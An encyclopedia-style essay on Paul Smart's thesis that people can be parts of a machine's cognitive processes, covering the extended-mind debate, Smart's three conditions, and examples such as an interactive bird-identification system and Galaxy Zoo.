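# Human-extended machine cognition, Paul Smart's reversal of the extended mind

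## The extended mind and Smart's reversal of it

Human-extended machine cognition (HEMC) is the idea that a person can be a literal part of the process by which a machine thinks. Paul R. Smart, who works in electronics and computer science at the University of Southampton, states it most fully in his 2018 paper *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*. HEMC reverses an older and better-known idea, the extended mind, which holds that a tool such as a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Most of what is controversial about HEMC is also controversial about the extended mind, so this section explains the older idea first.

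Both ideas oppose the natural assumption that the brain does all of a person's thinking. Smart calls this the neurocentric view. He cites Stevan Harnad and Itiel Dror, who wrote in 2006 that cognition stops at the thinker's sensor and effector surfaces, roughly where light and sound come in and movements go out. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, defended the opposite view under the name of active externalism: the physical machinery of a mind can include things outside the brain and body, when they play an active part in its processing. The word "active" sets the view apart from an earlier externalism about the contents of thoughts, which Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had developed. In Putnam's and Burge's cases the outside facts that matter lie mostly in the thinker's past, and a difference in them need make no difference to behaviour. Clark and Chalmers wanted outside things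 that do some of the work now. (A footnote explains that the two names stand in order of degree of belief in the central thesis, which puts Clark first.)

### Processes and beliefs outside the head

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples comes from the computer game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine turning a shape or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that an imagined quarter-turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds and a physical one about 300, including 200 to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to place it once they know. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems clearly to be part of that player's thinking, and the button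 does the same computational job. The remaining difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the button is outside it, and whether that matters is the question in dispute.

From this they draw a rule, now known as the Parity Principle. If a part of the world does a job during a task, and we would without hesitation call that job part of the cognitive process "were it done in the head", then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Only the job it does matters, regardless of its material or location.

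Smart uses the example of long multiplication, which he takes from Robert Wilson and Andy Clark. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. To multiply 4,716 by 3,852, a person has to work out four partial products, the longest of them eight digits, and remember them all until the addition at the end. With pen and paper, the person multiplies one digit by another, writes down the result, and looks back at it later. Psychologists divide working memory, the short-term store that holds things while we use them, into components, including a visuo-spatial sketchpad for images and layouts and a central executive that directs the rest. On Smart's account, the paper does the job of the sketchpad, while the person acts something like the central executive. By the Parity Principle, the paper is then part of the process of calculating.

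Someone could accept the Tetris argument and still hold that beliefs stay in the head, because a belief is a state, whereas rotating and multiplying are processes. Clark and Chalmers raise this objection and answer it with the example of Otto.

Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is sound, hears about it too, remembers the address and walks there. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for her. They reject the view that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, because it adds a pointless step to every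 explanation of what he does, as if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers count the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs because he consults it constantly, can access it easily, and automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, though they are unsure whether belief requires this. They doubt that most people's use of the internet would meet these conditions.

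Smart's thesis covers a machine's cognitive states as well as its processes, but his worked cases are all processes, and Otto plays no part in the 2018 argument. This makes the argument easier, because Smart needs people to do for a machine roughly what paper does for someone working out a sum, rather than to serve as its standing memory.

### Being part of a process and helping it along

Robert Rupert defends embedded cognition, the more cautious rival to extended cognition. He agrees that thinking depends "very heavily" on outside props but denies that the props are ever part of the thinking. On his view, when someone multiplies with pen and paper, the multiplication goes on inside the person, who sees digits, thinks and moves the pen. The marks on the paper make the next stretch of thinking easier.

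It is hard to see what experiment would decide between Clark and Chalmers's view and Rupert's. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the outside component lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would, but Rupert expects the same drop. A short-sighted person will also do worse at a written sum without glasses, and few people would call the glasses part of the arithmetic. Critics object on these grounds that the case for extended cognition confuses being causally coupled to a process with being a constituent of it.

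So the case has to rest on more than dependence. Mark Sprevak's *Extended Cognition* (2019), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the arguments into three families. Some appeal to similarity of function, as the Parity Principle does, some to the simpler and more fruitful psychology that would result from treating cognition as extended, and some to how closely brain, body and surroundings interact during a task. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity. We could describe a Scrabble player's shuffling of the tiles as a long series of inputs and actions, they write, but nobody would want to describe the same process in such a cumbersome way if it happened in the head.

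Smart relies mainly on function. He does not insist on one side of the dispute, either. In *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, Smart (2017) repeats Clark's remark that the choice between extended and embedded cognition is no "zero-sum game", and uses whichever suits the case. But the dispute matters more to his position than this suggests. If Rupert is right in every case, there is no HEMC, because people would help machines to think, sometimes a great deal, but would never be part of the thinking.

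### The reversal

Smart's thesis is that the causally active "physical vehicles" of a machine's cognitive states and processes "may, on occasion, include one or more human agents". Vehicles are the physical things that carry a process, such as neurons or circuits. People are therefore "candidate parts" of the extended realization base for the machine's cognitive abilities. A realization base is all the physical parts whose activity makes up a process, as opposed to things that only influence it, so by using the term Smart takes the extended side against Rupert.

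Smart calls the move from the extended mind to this thesis a "mental flip". When a person works with a device, we usually describe the person as the thinker and the device as a resource. Smart keeps the same coupled system but treats the device as the agent, which draws on the person as a resource for its task.

*Extended Cognition and the Internet* (Smart, 2017) describes a walker who comes across an odd-looking tree and holds a leaf up to a camera in a headset. An app on the walker's phone analyses the image and queries an online database, and the name of the species appears before the walker's eyes. Smart suggests that the walker's own ability to classify trees may extend through the phone and into the network. He uses the example only in this ordinary direction, but it can also be reversed. If the app had the task of naming the tree but could not tell from the image whether the leaf was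 hairy, it could prompt the walker to rub the leaf and report the answer, then use that answer to identify the species. The components would be the same, but the walker, headset and database would now extend the app's ability to classify trees.

Smart writes that the reversed case differs from the ordinary one only in where our attention falls. If nothing more were required, HEMC would be too easy to attribute, because any coupled pair could be described from either end, and whether a machine's cognition included you would depend on who was describing it. To avoid this, Smart relies heavily on the condition that the machine elements be the main source of control and coordination. In the reversed example, the app determines when to ask the walker and what to ask.

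Clark and Chalmers had already allowed that one person could be an external part of another's mind. They saw no reason in principle why one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could not do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. They also suggested that the waiter at a customer's favourite restaurant might hold the customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. Smart describes HEMC as a form of this socially extended cognition in which a machine takes the place of the person whose mind is extended.

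Smart's thesis includes the words "on occasion", so it commits him only to some episodes, which may be short. Clark's 2008 rewording of the Parity Principle, which the philosopher Michael Wheeler quotes, has a similar limit, under which the outside thing is part of the process "(for that time)". On that reading, someone who answers a single question for a machine could be part of its processing only while answering it.

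The thesis also doesn't imply that machines are conscious. Clark and Chalmers note that much human cognition, such as memory retrieval, happens without consciousness, and Sprevak limits extended cognition to the information-processing side of mental life. Smart does assume that things other than brains can have cognition, and his argument won't persuade anyone who rejects this. He takes the assumption from functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, regardless of what plays that role.

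Using a device does not make someone part of it. Online shoppers shape what a shop's software recommends, but Smart treats this as embedded cognition, in which the shoppers influence the process from outside.

### Where the idea came from

Smart was not the first to apply the extended mind to artificial intelligence. *Reshaping the human condition* (Zonneveld, Dijstelbloem and Ringoir, 2008), a book about human enhancement, included a chapter by Catholijn Jonker called "Extended Mind from an Artificial Intelligence Perspective". By Smart's account, Jonker surveyed what AI systems might gain from cognitive extension but did not explicitly address building people into a machine's processing, which Smart set out to do.

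Smart introduced the term HEMC in two papers published eleven days apart in January 2017. *Situating Machine Intelligence*, the earlier paper, contains both the name and the mental flip. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* surveys how the internet might extend human minds. It discusses the reversal only near the end, in a treatment Smart calls cursory, but it has the best image for the idea. Smart describes the devices we use to go online as two-way "plug points" through which we plug into online systems and they can plug into us.

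Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his mind partly because it is always within reach. For most of the history of computing, people were not nearly as available to machines. Smart argues that the internet is now so much a part of daily life that a machine can treat human society as a more or less ever-present resource, much as a person treats nearby objects. This argument addresses only availability. It does not settle whether people have the right "functional poise" to be components of anything, a question Smart himself expected objectors to raise.

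The work was part of SOCIAM, a project on the theory and practice of social machines at the universities of Southampton, Oxford and Edinburgh, funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Social machines are systems, usually on the Web, in which people and computers share the work. SOCIAM's short project page, *Machine Intelligence and Extended Cognition*, presents HEMC as a new concept in the philosophy of mind, alongside research on how contact with people online gives machines opportunities to learn. Smart then gave a full account of the idea in a fifteen-page article in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2018, which sets out conditions for recognising a genuine case and describes an existing system that he believes meets them.

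### Why Smart thinks it matters

In *Situating Machine Intelligence*, Smart gives two reasons for taking an interest in HEMC. One is that it connects the philosophy of extended cognition with human computation, the design of computing systems that assign some steps of a task to people. Human computation practitioners had typically worked without reference to the philosophy of mind, and philosophers of extended cognition had paid little attention to them. Yet both groups cared about complementarity, the way that unlike parts can work well together because they are good at different things. This reason seems right, and it doesn't require the thesis to be true. A follower of Rupert could learn just as much from the human computation literature.

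His other reason is that HEMC may point towards more capable AI. Clark argued in 2003 that human brains are special because they can enter into deep and complex relationships with external props and aids. Smart reasons that if this explains human intelligence, machines might reach a similar level in the same way, by drawing on surroundings that include us. He adds that it may be "somewhat unfair" to expect human-level success from a system with only one kind of information processing.

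In the 2018 paper, Smart keeps both reasons and adds a philosophical one. Clark had proposed in 2008 that human cognition can spread beyond the organism but remains centred on the organism, especially its brain. Smart finds this proposal too biological, because in HEMC a machine is at the centre. Clark was writing about human cognition, so Smart is asking to generalise the proposal more than refuting it. He would keep the idea of a controlling agent at the centre but drop the requirement that the agent be alive.

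The hope for better AI is the most speculative of the three. People may rely on props because their brains are short of something that machines have plenty of. A computer, for example, does not need paper to keep track of four partial products. Neural networks have also improved greatly since 2017 without a person supplying any step while they produce an answer, which counts against the stronger suggestion that one kind of processing would not be enough. This progress does not count against the narrower point that a machine can gain by consulting people on any step of a task that they still do better.

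## When a person counts as part of a machine's cognition

Smart counts an episode of machine processing as HEMC if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a process that we are prepared to call cognitive.
2. People and technology together make up its realization base.
3. The technological parts are the main source of agential control and coordination.

Smart concedes that all three conditions raise problems, and he has the most trouble with the control condition. Some critics, though, would object first to his use of the word "cognitive".

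### Whether the process is cognitive

Philosophers have no agreed account of what makes a process cognitive (a "mark of the cognitive"), and Smart does not offer one. Instead, he adapts Clark and Chalmers's Parity Principle into a test for machines, which he calls the Parity Principle for Machine Cognition. Under this test, we should call a machine process, such as picking out objects in an image, cognitive if we would call it cognitive were it to happen inside a person's head. Smart's principle is about whether a whole process is cognitive, while Clark and Chalmers use theirs to decide whether something external is part of a cognitive process.

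In a footnote, Smart accepts that his test does not provide a mark of the cognitive and will not work for every machine. Some machine processes may be so unlike anything a brain could do efficiently that we have no clear intuition about them. We can't use the test to decide whether such a process is too alien to be cognitive or is a new kind of cognition. This matters little for Smart's own examples, which are all things that people can do, such as sorting pictures of galaxies.

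A more serious difficulty is that a task differs from the process that accomplishes it. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, accept the original Parity Principle, which they take to mean only that being in the head is not the mark of the cognitive. But they deny that whatever performs a cognitive-looking task must do so by a cognitive process. An electric garage door, for example, uses a beam of light and a sensor to detect whether someone is standing under it. Smart words his test in terms of processes, so it can handle this case. Few of us would call a beam and a sensor cognitive even if we found them in a skull. When he applies the test, however, he tends to argue from the task. He says that software for classifying galaxies performs a cognitive task because it is "the same basic task" that people used to perform. By Adams and Aizawa's reasoning, this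 doesn't show that the software's process is cognitive, because that depends on how the software does the task.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa also propose their own mark of cognition, which is that it consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content. The word "dog" and a stop sign have derived content, because they mean what they do only by social convention. A thought about a dog has non-derived content, because it meets some natural condition that does not depend on anything else already having a meaning. Philosophers disagree about what that condition is. The symbols in an ordinary computer seem to have derived content, since they mean what programmers and users take them to mean.

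Smart replies that some machines, especially those built more like brains, may have non-derived content. He also argues that Adams and Aizawa require only some of the representations in a cognitive process to have such content. The people in an HEMC system have such representations in their brains, so an extended machine might qualify as cognitive even if an unextended one does not.

This second reply meets the requirement as stated, because Adams and Aizawa rule out only processes that contain no non-derived content. It also has some support from Clark, who told Adams and Aizawa that a part need not have every property of the whole. A monkey may think that there is a spiral in front of it, although no single neuron in its visual cortex thinks so. But in Clark's cases the agent supplies the non-derived content and the tool has none, as when Otto reads and understands his notebook. In Smart's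 reply, the machine is the agent and the person supplies the content.

Suppose a volunteer looks at a photograph and thinks that it shows a crater. Adams and Aizawa can say that this cognitive process took place in the volunteer and that the machine passed messages back and forth. They point out that not every component of an air-conditioning system conditions air, and in the same way a system could contain a thinker without the thinking spreading to the rest of it. Smart therefore needs another reason to count the thought as the machine's too, and it would have to come from the control condition. Counting the thought as the machine's is also awkward because a machine without content of its own would have no cognition to extend, so it would begin to think when the volunteer logged on and stop when the volunteer logged off.

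The reply that some machines have non-derived content is the safer of the two because it avoids all this. Adams and Aizawa supported their view partly with a list of things that brains could do and electronic devices could not, including handling language and recognising faces. Computers now do both. Adams and Aizawa can still say that computers do them on different principles from brains, but their argument then depends on that difference alone.

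### Whether the person is a part

Smart's case for counting people as components is a thought experiment about substitution. It goes roughly like this:

1. A computing system does something intelligent without help. Its circuit boards, processors and disks are parts of the machinery that realizes what it does.
2. Now a person takes over one subroutine, with the same timing and the same outputs, so that the system as a whole performs exactly as before.
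3. If a back-up processor had taken over the subroutine, we would have counted it as part of the machinery.
4. The person does the same job that the back-up processor would have done.
5. So the person is part of the machinery too.

The argument also needs the premise that doing the same job is enough to make something a part. Smart accepts this, writing that the person is "no different to any other component" from a functional point of view.

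Smart also gives a real example, Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify galaxies by shape using images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. He supposes that computer vision improves until software can do all the classifying. The software would then be part of what realizes the classification, since nothing else could be. Because the task is the same, he concludes that the volunteers and the machines together realized a cognitive process in the original version. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the volunteers were part of some process, not that the process belonged to the website.

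Smart's most striking case starts from Clickworkers, an early crowdsourcing project in which volunteers marked craters on pictures of Mars taken by the Mars Global Surveyor spacecraft. In the version he imagines, software sharpens the outlines of possible craters and cuts the pictures into tiles. Viewers watch five tiles a second while electrodes on their scalps (EEG) record the brief electrical responses that occur when a brain detects a target. The software then reconciles each viewer's recordings with those of other viewers and with its own image analysis. Nobody had built this system, though Smart cites experiments that used similar techniques.

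Smart calls the viewers' brains "neural wideware". Clark had used "wideware" for the outside things that help make up a person's extended cognitive circuits and had expressly excluded anything in the brain, but a human brain is outside the machine.

A volunteer who marks a crater gives the machine an answer, so it is natural to think of the volunteer as an adviser. A viewer whose visual responses go straight to the software through EEG, without any decision to report them, looks much more like a component. But Adams and Aizawa would say that a closer connection does not by itself make the viewer part of the machine's cognition. A motor neuron is very closely connected to the muscle it causes to contract, but it is not part of the muscle. They call the mistake of inferring "X is part of the thinking" from "X is causally coupled to a thinker" the coupling-constitution fallacy, and they mock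 it with the example of a pencil that thinks that two and two make four because a mathematician is holding it.

Smart does not commit this fallacy, at least in the substitution argument. He counts the person as a part because they do the same job as other things we already accept as parts, not because they are connected to the machine. The difficulty is in why we accept those other things. A back-up processor sits in the same box as the main one and runs the same instructions. If the system instead sent the subroutine to a commercial service on another continent, some engineers would call the service part of the system, while others would say that the system merely uses it. Smart relies on a case of this kind when he returns to the craters. He thinks we would be unlikely to deny that automated image analysis services were part of the crater-mapping machinery. A defender of embedded cognition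 could deny it without much difficulty, and could then say the same about the viewers. Our intuition is firm about the back-up processor, which is the case least like a stranger at the other end of a web connection.

Smart stipulates that the person's timing and outputs are identical to the hardware's, but not how the person produces them. Adams and Aizawa would accept a closer substitution. If surgeons replaced the light-sensitive cells of someone's retina with synthetic ones that responded to light and handled neurotransmitters just as the old ones had, the person's cognition might well extend into the implants. Those cells match the originals down to the chemistry, whereas a person who stands in for a subroutine matches the hardware only at its inputs and outputs and does something quite different in between. Both sides agree that sameness of function matters, but they disagree about how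 finely to describe the function. Smart needs a coarse description, because on a fine one step 4 is false for nearly every person and every processor.

### A reply from mechanisms

Smart returned to the question of what counts as a part four years later, in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* (Smart, 2022). The paper examines the proposal that philosophers should settle disputes about extended cognition by looking for mechanisms, as biologists do. A mechanism is a set of components whose organised activity produces some phenomenon. On this approach, whether a person is part of a machine's cognition depends on how to tell the components of a mechanism from things that merely affect it.

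One popular answer is that something is a component of a system if changing it changes what the system does, and changing what the system does changes it. Smart reports that this answer faces problems. The philosophers Baumgartner and Wilutzky concluded in 2017 that no experiment could determine whether cognitive processes have parts outside the brain. Smart thinks this is too pessimistic, because experiments are not the only way to identify a thing's parts. For example, a car engineer knows without running a test that the piston is part of the engine.

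This point should help HEMC more than it helps the extended mind, because Galaxy Zoo, unlike the pairing of Otto and his notebook, has designers, who know which steps they left to people. But the design doesn't settle whether the volunteers are part of the system, since a designer can diagram them as components or as outside users and the software will run the same either way.

The 2022 paper has a better reply to the embedded view, though it concedes part of that view. Mechanisms are always mechanisms *for* something, and their borders depend on what we want to explain. If we want to explain how a written multiplication gets done, the paper is a component. If we want to explain how the person decides what to write next, the mechanism is inside the person and the paper is only a cause. Smart suspects that much of the disagreement between extended and embedded cognition comes from the two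 sides explaining different things. On this account, the viewers in the crater system are components of the mechanism that maps craters but not of the mechanism by which the software sorts and combines its data.

The drawback is that "people are parts of machine cognition" is neither true nor false until we say what we are explaining, and someone has to argue that cognitive science should study the larger phenomenon. Smart recognises that this is hard to do. He writes that if cognition is whatever produces flexible, intelligent behaviour, long multiplication favours the embedded view, because the intelligence seems to come from the person. Much of the intelligence in the crater system also seems to come from the people, but there they are supposed to be the resource and not the agent, so the same consideration counts against attributing the process to the machine.

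### Whose process it is

A cognitive process that includes both people and software might be an ordinary case of the extended mind, in which the software extends the people. Smart includes the control condition to exclude such cases. In 2022 he compared an AI system used as a person's tool with a person serving as an AI system's component, and noted that the two cases could have exactly the same parts, connections and flow of information. Smart, Hall and Boniface had already concluded in *Extended Computation* (2021) that an account of the mechanism is unlikely to be enough to distinguish the cases, so something else has to determine whether the process belongs to the person or the AI system.

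The owner might also be the whole system that includes both the person and the machine. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a large ship works out its position with charts and instruments. Smart holds that this process belongs to the ship as a whole. He therefore calls it distributed rather than extended cognition, because no part of it lies outside its owner. Smart and colleagues apply the distinction to human computation. A system of people and computers is extended only if we ascribe the cognitive capacity to the technological component alone. Galaxy Zoo may not meet this condition, because when we say that it classifies galaxies, we seem to mean the whole project, volunteers included.

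For a machine to own the cognitive process, Smart holds that it should create, coordinate and control the circuit. It should bring people into the task, direct what passes between them and the other parts, and keep the arrangement going. He adapts this idea from Clark, who compared a person using notebooks and diagrams to a spider, which spins and maintains the web it depends on. Following Clark, Smart describes these activities as metacognitive. They use knowledge of which strategies tend to succeed to select one that suits the task and the available resources. A website that showed every visitor the same pictures in a fixed order would do very little of this. Smart's main example, a bird-identification system that chooses its questions as it goes along, does much more.

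Smart calls this condition perhaps the most problematic of the three, because it requires us to credit a machine with a cognitive ability in the way that we credit a scholar with a paper, however much the scholar relied on notes and software. He says such judgements are guided by which parts steer the flow of information, which do most of the processing, and which deserve the credit or blame. These criteria can conflict. In the crater system, the software does the steering, but the viewers' brains do much of the recognising. Judging by who created the system is also difficult, since programmers made the software and decided that it should consult people. Smart could answer that the relevant part is the one that assembles the circuit during the task. In 2022 he listed creation, control and responsibility as the criteria that philosophers had tried, and wrote that it "remains unclear" how to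 resolve the problem. A further question is whether software is an agent at all.

Smart adds to the difficulty by saying that the technological elements must be "a particular focus of attention" where control is concerned. If he means our attention, then ownership depends on the observer, and anyone can reverse it in any coupled pair by shifting their focus. The condition can determine whose cognition it is only if control is a fact about the system.

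An account of when a person counts as part of a machine's cognition also has to fix the machine's borders. Human cognition extends when it crosses the skin, but a robot that did long multiplication with pen and paper would have no skin. Smart suggests that we measure extension from the borders of whatever owns the process, and warns that those borders must not move while the process runs. If the machine grew to include the people, nothing would be outside it and its cognition would not be extended. So the people have to be parts of the machine's process without becoming parts of the machine. This is hard to reconcile with the substitution argument, in which a person counts because they are just like a back-up processor, which is part of the machine. Smart can keep both claims only if he has some independent way of saying where the machine ends.

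### Clark's organism at the centre

Clark held a similar view about control in the human case. In 2008 he proposed that human cognition can spread beyond the organism but stays centred on it, which he called the Hypothesis of Organism-Centred Cognition. Smart complains that this hypothesis is too biocentric, but that does not refute it, since no fact about machines can contradict a claim about human cognition.

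The last sentence of Clark's hypothesis does give Smart some grounds for objection, because it describes cognition in general as "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". Taken alone, it would be false if any machine had cognition, extended or not. But the sentence sums up a claim about people, and Smart reads Clark in the same generous way elsewhere in the paper. When he introduces neural wideware, he says that it would be "somewhat unfair" to see it as an attack on Clark, because Clark was writing about individual human cognition. The same defence applies to the hypothesis. Smart also doesn't need HEMC to argue for a more general principle, since the example of the robot with pen and paper would be enough, and it involves no people.

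Hutchins (2011), in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, challenges Clark's account of human cognition. He begins with a "mental flip" that Clark had described, in which the biologist Richard Dawkins asked his colleagues to see an organism as a gene's way of replicating itself. Kiverstein and Newsome (2012), in *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, explain that Hutchins wanted another such flip, in which we see cultural practices as an important source of the constraints that organise cognitive processes. For instance, someone who multiplies on paper uses columns and a rule for carrying that they did not invent, and these do much to determine what happens next. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, contrast Hutchins's view with the extended mind. On his view, some cognitive systems have one clear centre, some have several and some have none.

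Smart cites Hutchins as a fellow critic of Clark's hypothesis, but Hutchins's position also creates a problem for Smart's own account. Smart wants to put a machine at the centre of the cognitive system, where Clark had put the organism, and the control condition requires the system to have a centre. If an arrangement of software and volunteers has no centre, the people in it may well be parts of a cognitive process, but there is no machine whose cognition they extend.

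## People who answer a machine's questions and people whose data train it

Smart's main real-world example of HEMC is a system that identifies birds in photographs by asking people what they see. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) describes it most fully, building on versions from 2010 and 2011. The "blind" partner is a computer, which in 2014 had trouble making out a bird's beak but could store the features of 200 species. The "ignorant" partner is a person who can't name an indigo bunting but can see that its belly is blue.

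A session goes like this:

1. Vision software looks for the parts of the bird in the photograph and gives each species a probability.
2. The software calculates which question would help most and puts it to the user. It may be a multiple-choice question about, say, the colour of the wing, or a request to click on the beak.
3. The user answers. For a question about colour or shape, the user also marks the answer as a guess, probable or definite.
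4. The software updates the probabilities and goes back to step 2.

The software allows for mistaken answers. One person may call brown what another calls buff, so Branson and colleagues collected answers from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and used them to estimate how people tend to describe each species. A mistaken answer then makes the right species less likely without ruling it out. If people never made mistakes, about eight yes-or-no questions would identify one species out of 200, even without vision software. With real answers and no allowance for error, accuracy levelled off at around 20%.

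On its own, the vision software was right about 56% of the time. In simulated sessions, the system needed an average of 21 seconds of question answering to reach the right species, compared with 77 seconds when the vision software was switched off. Nobody answered questions during these simulations, because the software looked up answers the researchers had already collected for every question about every picture. So only the live version, which they tried on 27 people, can be a case of HEMC. The vision software was 30% accurate in that trial. Twenty users with no experience of birdwatching or the system identified 54% of their birds correctly, at 74 seconds a bird. Three expert birders identified 93% correctly, at 32 seconds a bird.

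Computers no longer need this help, at least on the same set of pictures. *H3Former* (2025) lists methods published between 2020 and 2023 that classify 88% to 92% of them correctly without anyone answering questions. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) reports almost 88% using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, without retraining it on birds. The bird system is therefore a weak argument for building people into machines today, but that doesn't affect whether the people who used it in 2014 were parts of a machine's cognition.

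### Choosing the next question

Smart puts most weight on step 2, in which the software chooses what to ask. Branson and colleagues measure the software's uncertainty by its entropy, which is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each species and the sum runs over all of them. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer.

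In an invented example, four species, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and people never make mistakes. The entropy is 2 bits, which two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would remove.

| Question | Species with the answer "yes" | Average uncertainty left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the belly blue? | A and B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Does it have a crest? | A | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Does it have wings? | A, B, C and D | 2 bits | 0 bits |

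The figure for the crest is an average over two outcomes. A quarter of the time the answer is "yes", and no uncertainty remains. Three quarters of the time it is "no", and three equally likely species remain, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. The average is three quarters of 1.58, or about 1.19 bits.

Suppose that A and B also have conical beaks and that C and D do not. At the start, asking about the beak provides one bit of information, just as asking about the belly does, but once the user has described the belly, asking about the beak provides none. The best question therefore depends on what the software has already found out, and no fixed list of questions could be best for every photograph.

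Errors and delays also affect which question is best to ask. If people misjudged the belly one time in ten, asking about it would gain only 0.53 bits, and asking about the crest would be better. Branson and colleagues divide each question's gain by the time people usually take to answer it. In their simulations, this cut the average time from 33 seconds to 21, compared with 42 seconds when questions were chosen at random.

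### Who controls the bird system

Smart argues that the bird system meets all three of his conditions. He says it meets the control condition because the software chooses which questions to ask. It bases them on the current state of the problem, which he calls "active engagement". It also takes account of what people are good at and combines their answers with its own analysis. On his account, the system involves people only when the vision software isn't confident in its own analysis.

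Smart connects this with Clark's Principle of Ecological Assembly. According to Clark, a canny thinker tends to "recruit, on the spot, whatever mix of problem-solving resources" will give an acceptable result with the least effort. Someone might do a short sum mentally but use a pen when the numbers get longer. In his version of the principle, a machine recruits the resources, and people are among them.

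A machine can recruit people only if it can reach them. Smart points to what computer scientists call the "human cloud", a pool of people online whom software can call on much as it calls on rented storage or processors. Researchers had extended the languages that describe web services to describe people as well, and had written programming frameworks for combining large crowds with computers. In his 2017 paper *Situating Machine Intelligence*, Smart adds that people who are online may still be unwilling to help, or too slow to be useful.

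The system that Branson and colleagues built fits this picture less well than Smart suggests. In the live version, the user starts the session by bringing a photograph to identify, and also ends it. Ten likely species appear below each question, and the user can ignore the question, compare the photograph with other pictures of one of those species, and accept that species. So the user decides when to stop, rather than the software stopping at some level of confidence. The software also doesn't recruit anyone, because only the person who came to it for help can answer its questions.

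The bird software also doesn't fit Clark's principle, which describes a thinker saving its own effort. The software saves the user's effort, because its designers treated human time as precious and wanted to help people identify birds. That sounds like a tool that extends a person's abilities. Smart gives the technology the main credit or blame for the results, but the live trial doesn't clearly support this, because experts and novices did very differently with the same software. Branson and colleagues explain that the novices tended to accept a similar but wrong species, such as the wrong sparrow.

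The software controls only the middle of a session, between a start and an end controlled by the user, so the live system is a possible but not a clear case of HEMC. A clearer case would be software that worked through pictures from an automatic camera, stopped when it passed a set level of confidence, and sent paid strangers questions about only the difficult pictures. This is close to what Smart describes, and engineers could have built it in 2014.

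### Help that comes before the task

Popular Science's *Birders behold* reports that Van Horn went on to lead the research on Merlin, a bird identification app. According to R&D World, users of an early version of Merlin's photo tool still had to draw a box around the bird and then click on its bill, eye and tail. The app can now find the bird itself, having learned from people who did similar work in advance. In the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Bird ID Trivia*, Sam Heinrich explains that volunteers drew boxes around the birds in hundreds of thousands of photographs and named the species, and that researchers used the labeled photographs to train a neural network.

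A user who clicks on the bill while Merlin is working might be part of the process, but it is much harder to say this of a volunteer who drew a box years earlier. The 2018 paper contains little about such people, but Smart had discussed them in 2017 under the heading of scaffolded cognition, in which outside resources support a cognitive ability as it develops, until it can work without them. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on how adults support children's development. For example, an adult may hold up an infant who is learning to walk, and later the child walks unaided.

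Smart's first example is Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers labelled a large set of galaxy pictures. Sander Dieleman and colleagues used these to train a neural network to classify galaxies. Smart calls this a case of scaffolded cognitive development, because the network's ability is "free-standing" once training ends. So the same volunteers may be components of the original project's classifying, as Smart argues in 2018, but only scaffolding for the network.

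His other example is Herd It, an online game in which groups of players describe pieces of music. Luke Barrington and colleagues used the descriptions to train software to label music without the players. The software also selected which pieces the players heard, favouring those whose descriptions would improve it most. It therefore controlled the players' contributions much as the bird software did, yet Smart still classes the players as scaffolding. This seems right if the process in question is the finished software's labelling, because the players take no part in it and control alone does not make someone a component.

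Smart treats recommendation systems and web search differently, as cases of embedded cognition. Amazon and Netflix used collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on patterns in what customers choose. This spared them the enormous task of analysing how alike all their products are. PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, similarly uses links to a page as a sign of its value. In both cases, people have made the problem easier for the software, but Smart does not think they are "actively involved" in solving it.

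Smart doesn't define active involvement, but it can't require a deliberate contribution, because he counts the viewers in his imagined crater system as parts even though their brain responses go straight to the software. The difference between these viewers and a shopper seems to be that the crater software shows them a picture to get a response, which it then uses to finish the job. A shopper buys a kettle because they want a kettle, usually before the software starts work on anyone else's recommendations. On this reading, a person is a component only if the process uses them for one of its steps while it is running. A shop that displayed a product mainly to find out whether you would click on it would be closer to the bird system.

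### Language models and the people behind them

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people who, like those whose links PageRank uses, were never asked to help. But PageRank needs a record of the links to rank anything, while a language model can answer a question without access to its training text. A model that looks up documents as it answers is a different case. The writers are therefore scaffolding, like the Galaxy Zoo volunteers. Their past help doesn't make them parts of the model's thinking, just as teaching you arithmetic doesn't make your primary school teacher part of your later calculations.

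Smart's nearest case is Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which drew on encyclopedias, dictionaries and other resources that people had written for other purposes. He thought Watson was basically the same kind of symbol-manipulating device as earlier computers, but in different surroundings. He suggested that advanced machine intelligence might need a richer environment more than a breakthrough in machine learning. Language models partly support this, since they depend on the huge amount of text that people have put online, but they also depend on new kinds of neural network.

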